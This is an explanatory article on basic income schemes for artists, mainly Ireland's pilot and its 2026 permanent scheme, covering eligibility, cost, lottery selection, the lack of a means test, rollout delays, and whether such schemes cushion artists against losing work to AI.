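In *What happens when you give artists free money?*, Sanders and Piggott (2026) consider the study very rigorous. Its organisers paid participants hundreds of euros to complete surveys, and hardly anyone dropped out, but it left out effects on health care, homelessness and education.

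A similar scheme in New York, which gave 2,400 artists $1,000 a month for 18 months, had less encouraging results for earnings. *Testing the empirical validity of the work preference labor supply model* (2026) found that recipients spent 3.9 more hours a week on art and 2.4 fewer on other work, but earned less from both. They may have used the money to make art they cared about that didn't sell. The study compared them with a matched group rather than one chosen by lottery, so the result is less certain than Ireland's.

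Neither scheme was designed to address AI, and the published results don't show whether recipients used it. But a basic income helps artists equally whether they lose work because AI replaces them or because they refuse to use it. A payment of €325 a week comes to €16,900 a year before tax, so an illustrator who loses a client worth €5,000 a year can still pay her rent.

### Who gets the Irish payment?

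In 2026 Ireland replaced the pilot with a regular scheme for 2,000 artists, again at €325 a week. The government has set aside €34.4 million for a full year of payments in 2027 (Casey, 2026, *The Arts Council welcomes funding increase in Budget 2027*). More than 10,000 people applied, so at most one in five can get a place. Paying 10,000 artists would cost €169 million a year before tax and welfare savings.

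The scheme mostly avoids favouring people who are already successful. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026-2029 Guidelines for Application* (2026) requires three proofs that an applicant is a professional artist, such as a contract, a published credit or a review. A lottery then gives all eligible applicants the same chance, however well known they are. The proofs make it harder for beginners to qualify, but up to 100 places go to recent graduates, who need only a relevant degree.

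Some of the workers most at risk of losing work to AI may not qualify for a basic income for artists. The Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts Scheme 2026* (2026) says that working in arts advertising or promotion is not enough, because applicants must have an artistic practice of their own. A copywriter who has lost all her work to chatbots would therefore qualify only if she also did creative work such as writing poems or plays. The government also disqualifies anyone who uses AI to fill in the application form. This rule doesn't affect non-users, but it could make applying harder for an artist who struggles with written English.

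The lottery also has no means test, so a painter with a wealthy spouse can win a place while a poorer one misses out. In a public consultation, 97% of respondents wanted a permanent scheme, but nearly half thought payments should depend on need, according to BIEN's *Overview of the Basic Income for the Arts in Ireland pilot* (2025). The scheme supports people according to their profession, so someone who loses an office job to AI gets nothing from it. Its defenders can reply that audiences benefit from art too, and that artists' incomes are unusually unstable. A means test would direct more money to poor artists, but it might discourage them from earning more.

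The new scheme has started slowly. The government notified 780 successful applicants in mid-October and another 450 in November (Loughlin, 2026, *Rollout of Basic Income for arts Scheme described as a ‘shambles’*). By early December it had selected 1,247 and was still dealing with appeals. Baker, who writes for a network that campaigns for basic income, reports complaints that rejections came without clear explanations.

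Those who do get a place can keep it for only three years out of six. An illustrator who uses the payment to turn down AI work from 2026 will lose it in 2029, after three months of reduced payments, and by then her clients will probably have much better image generators.
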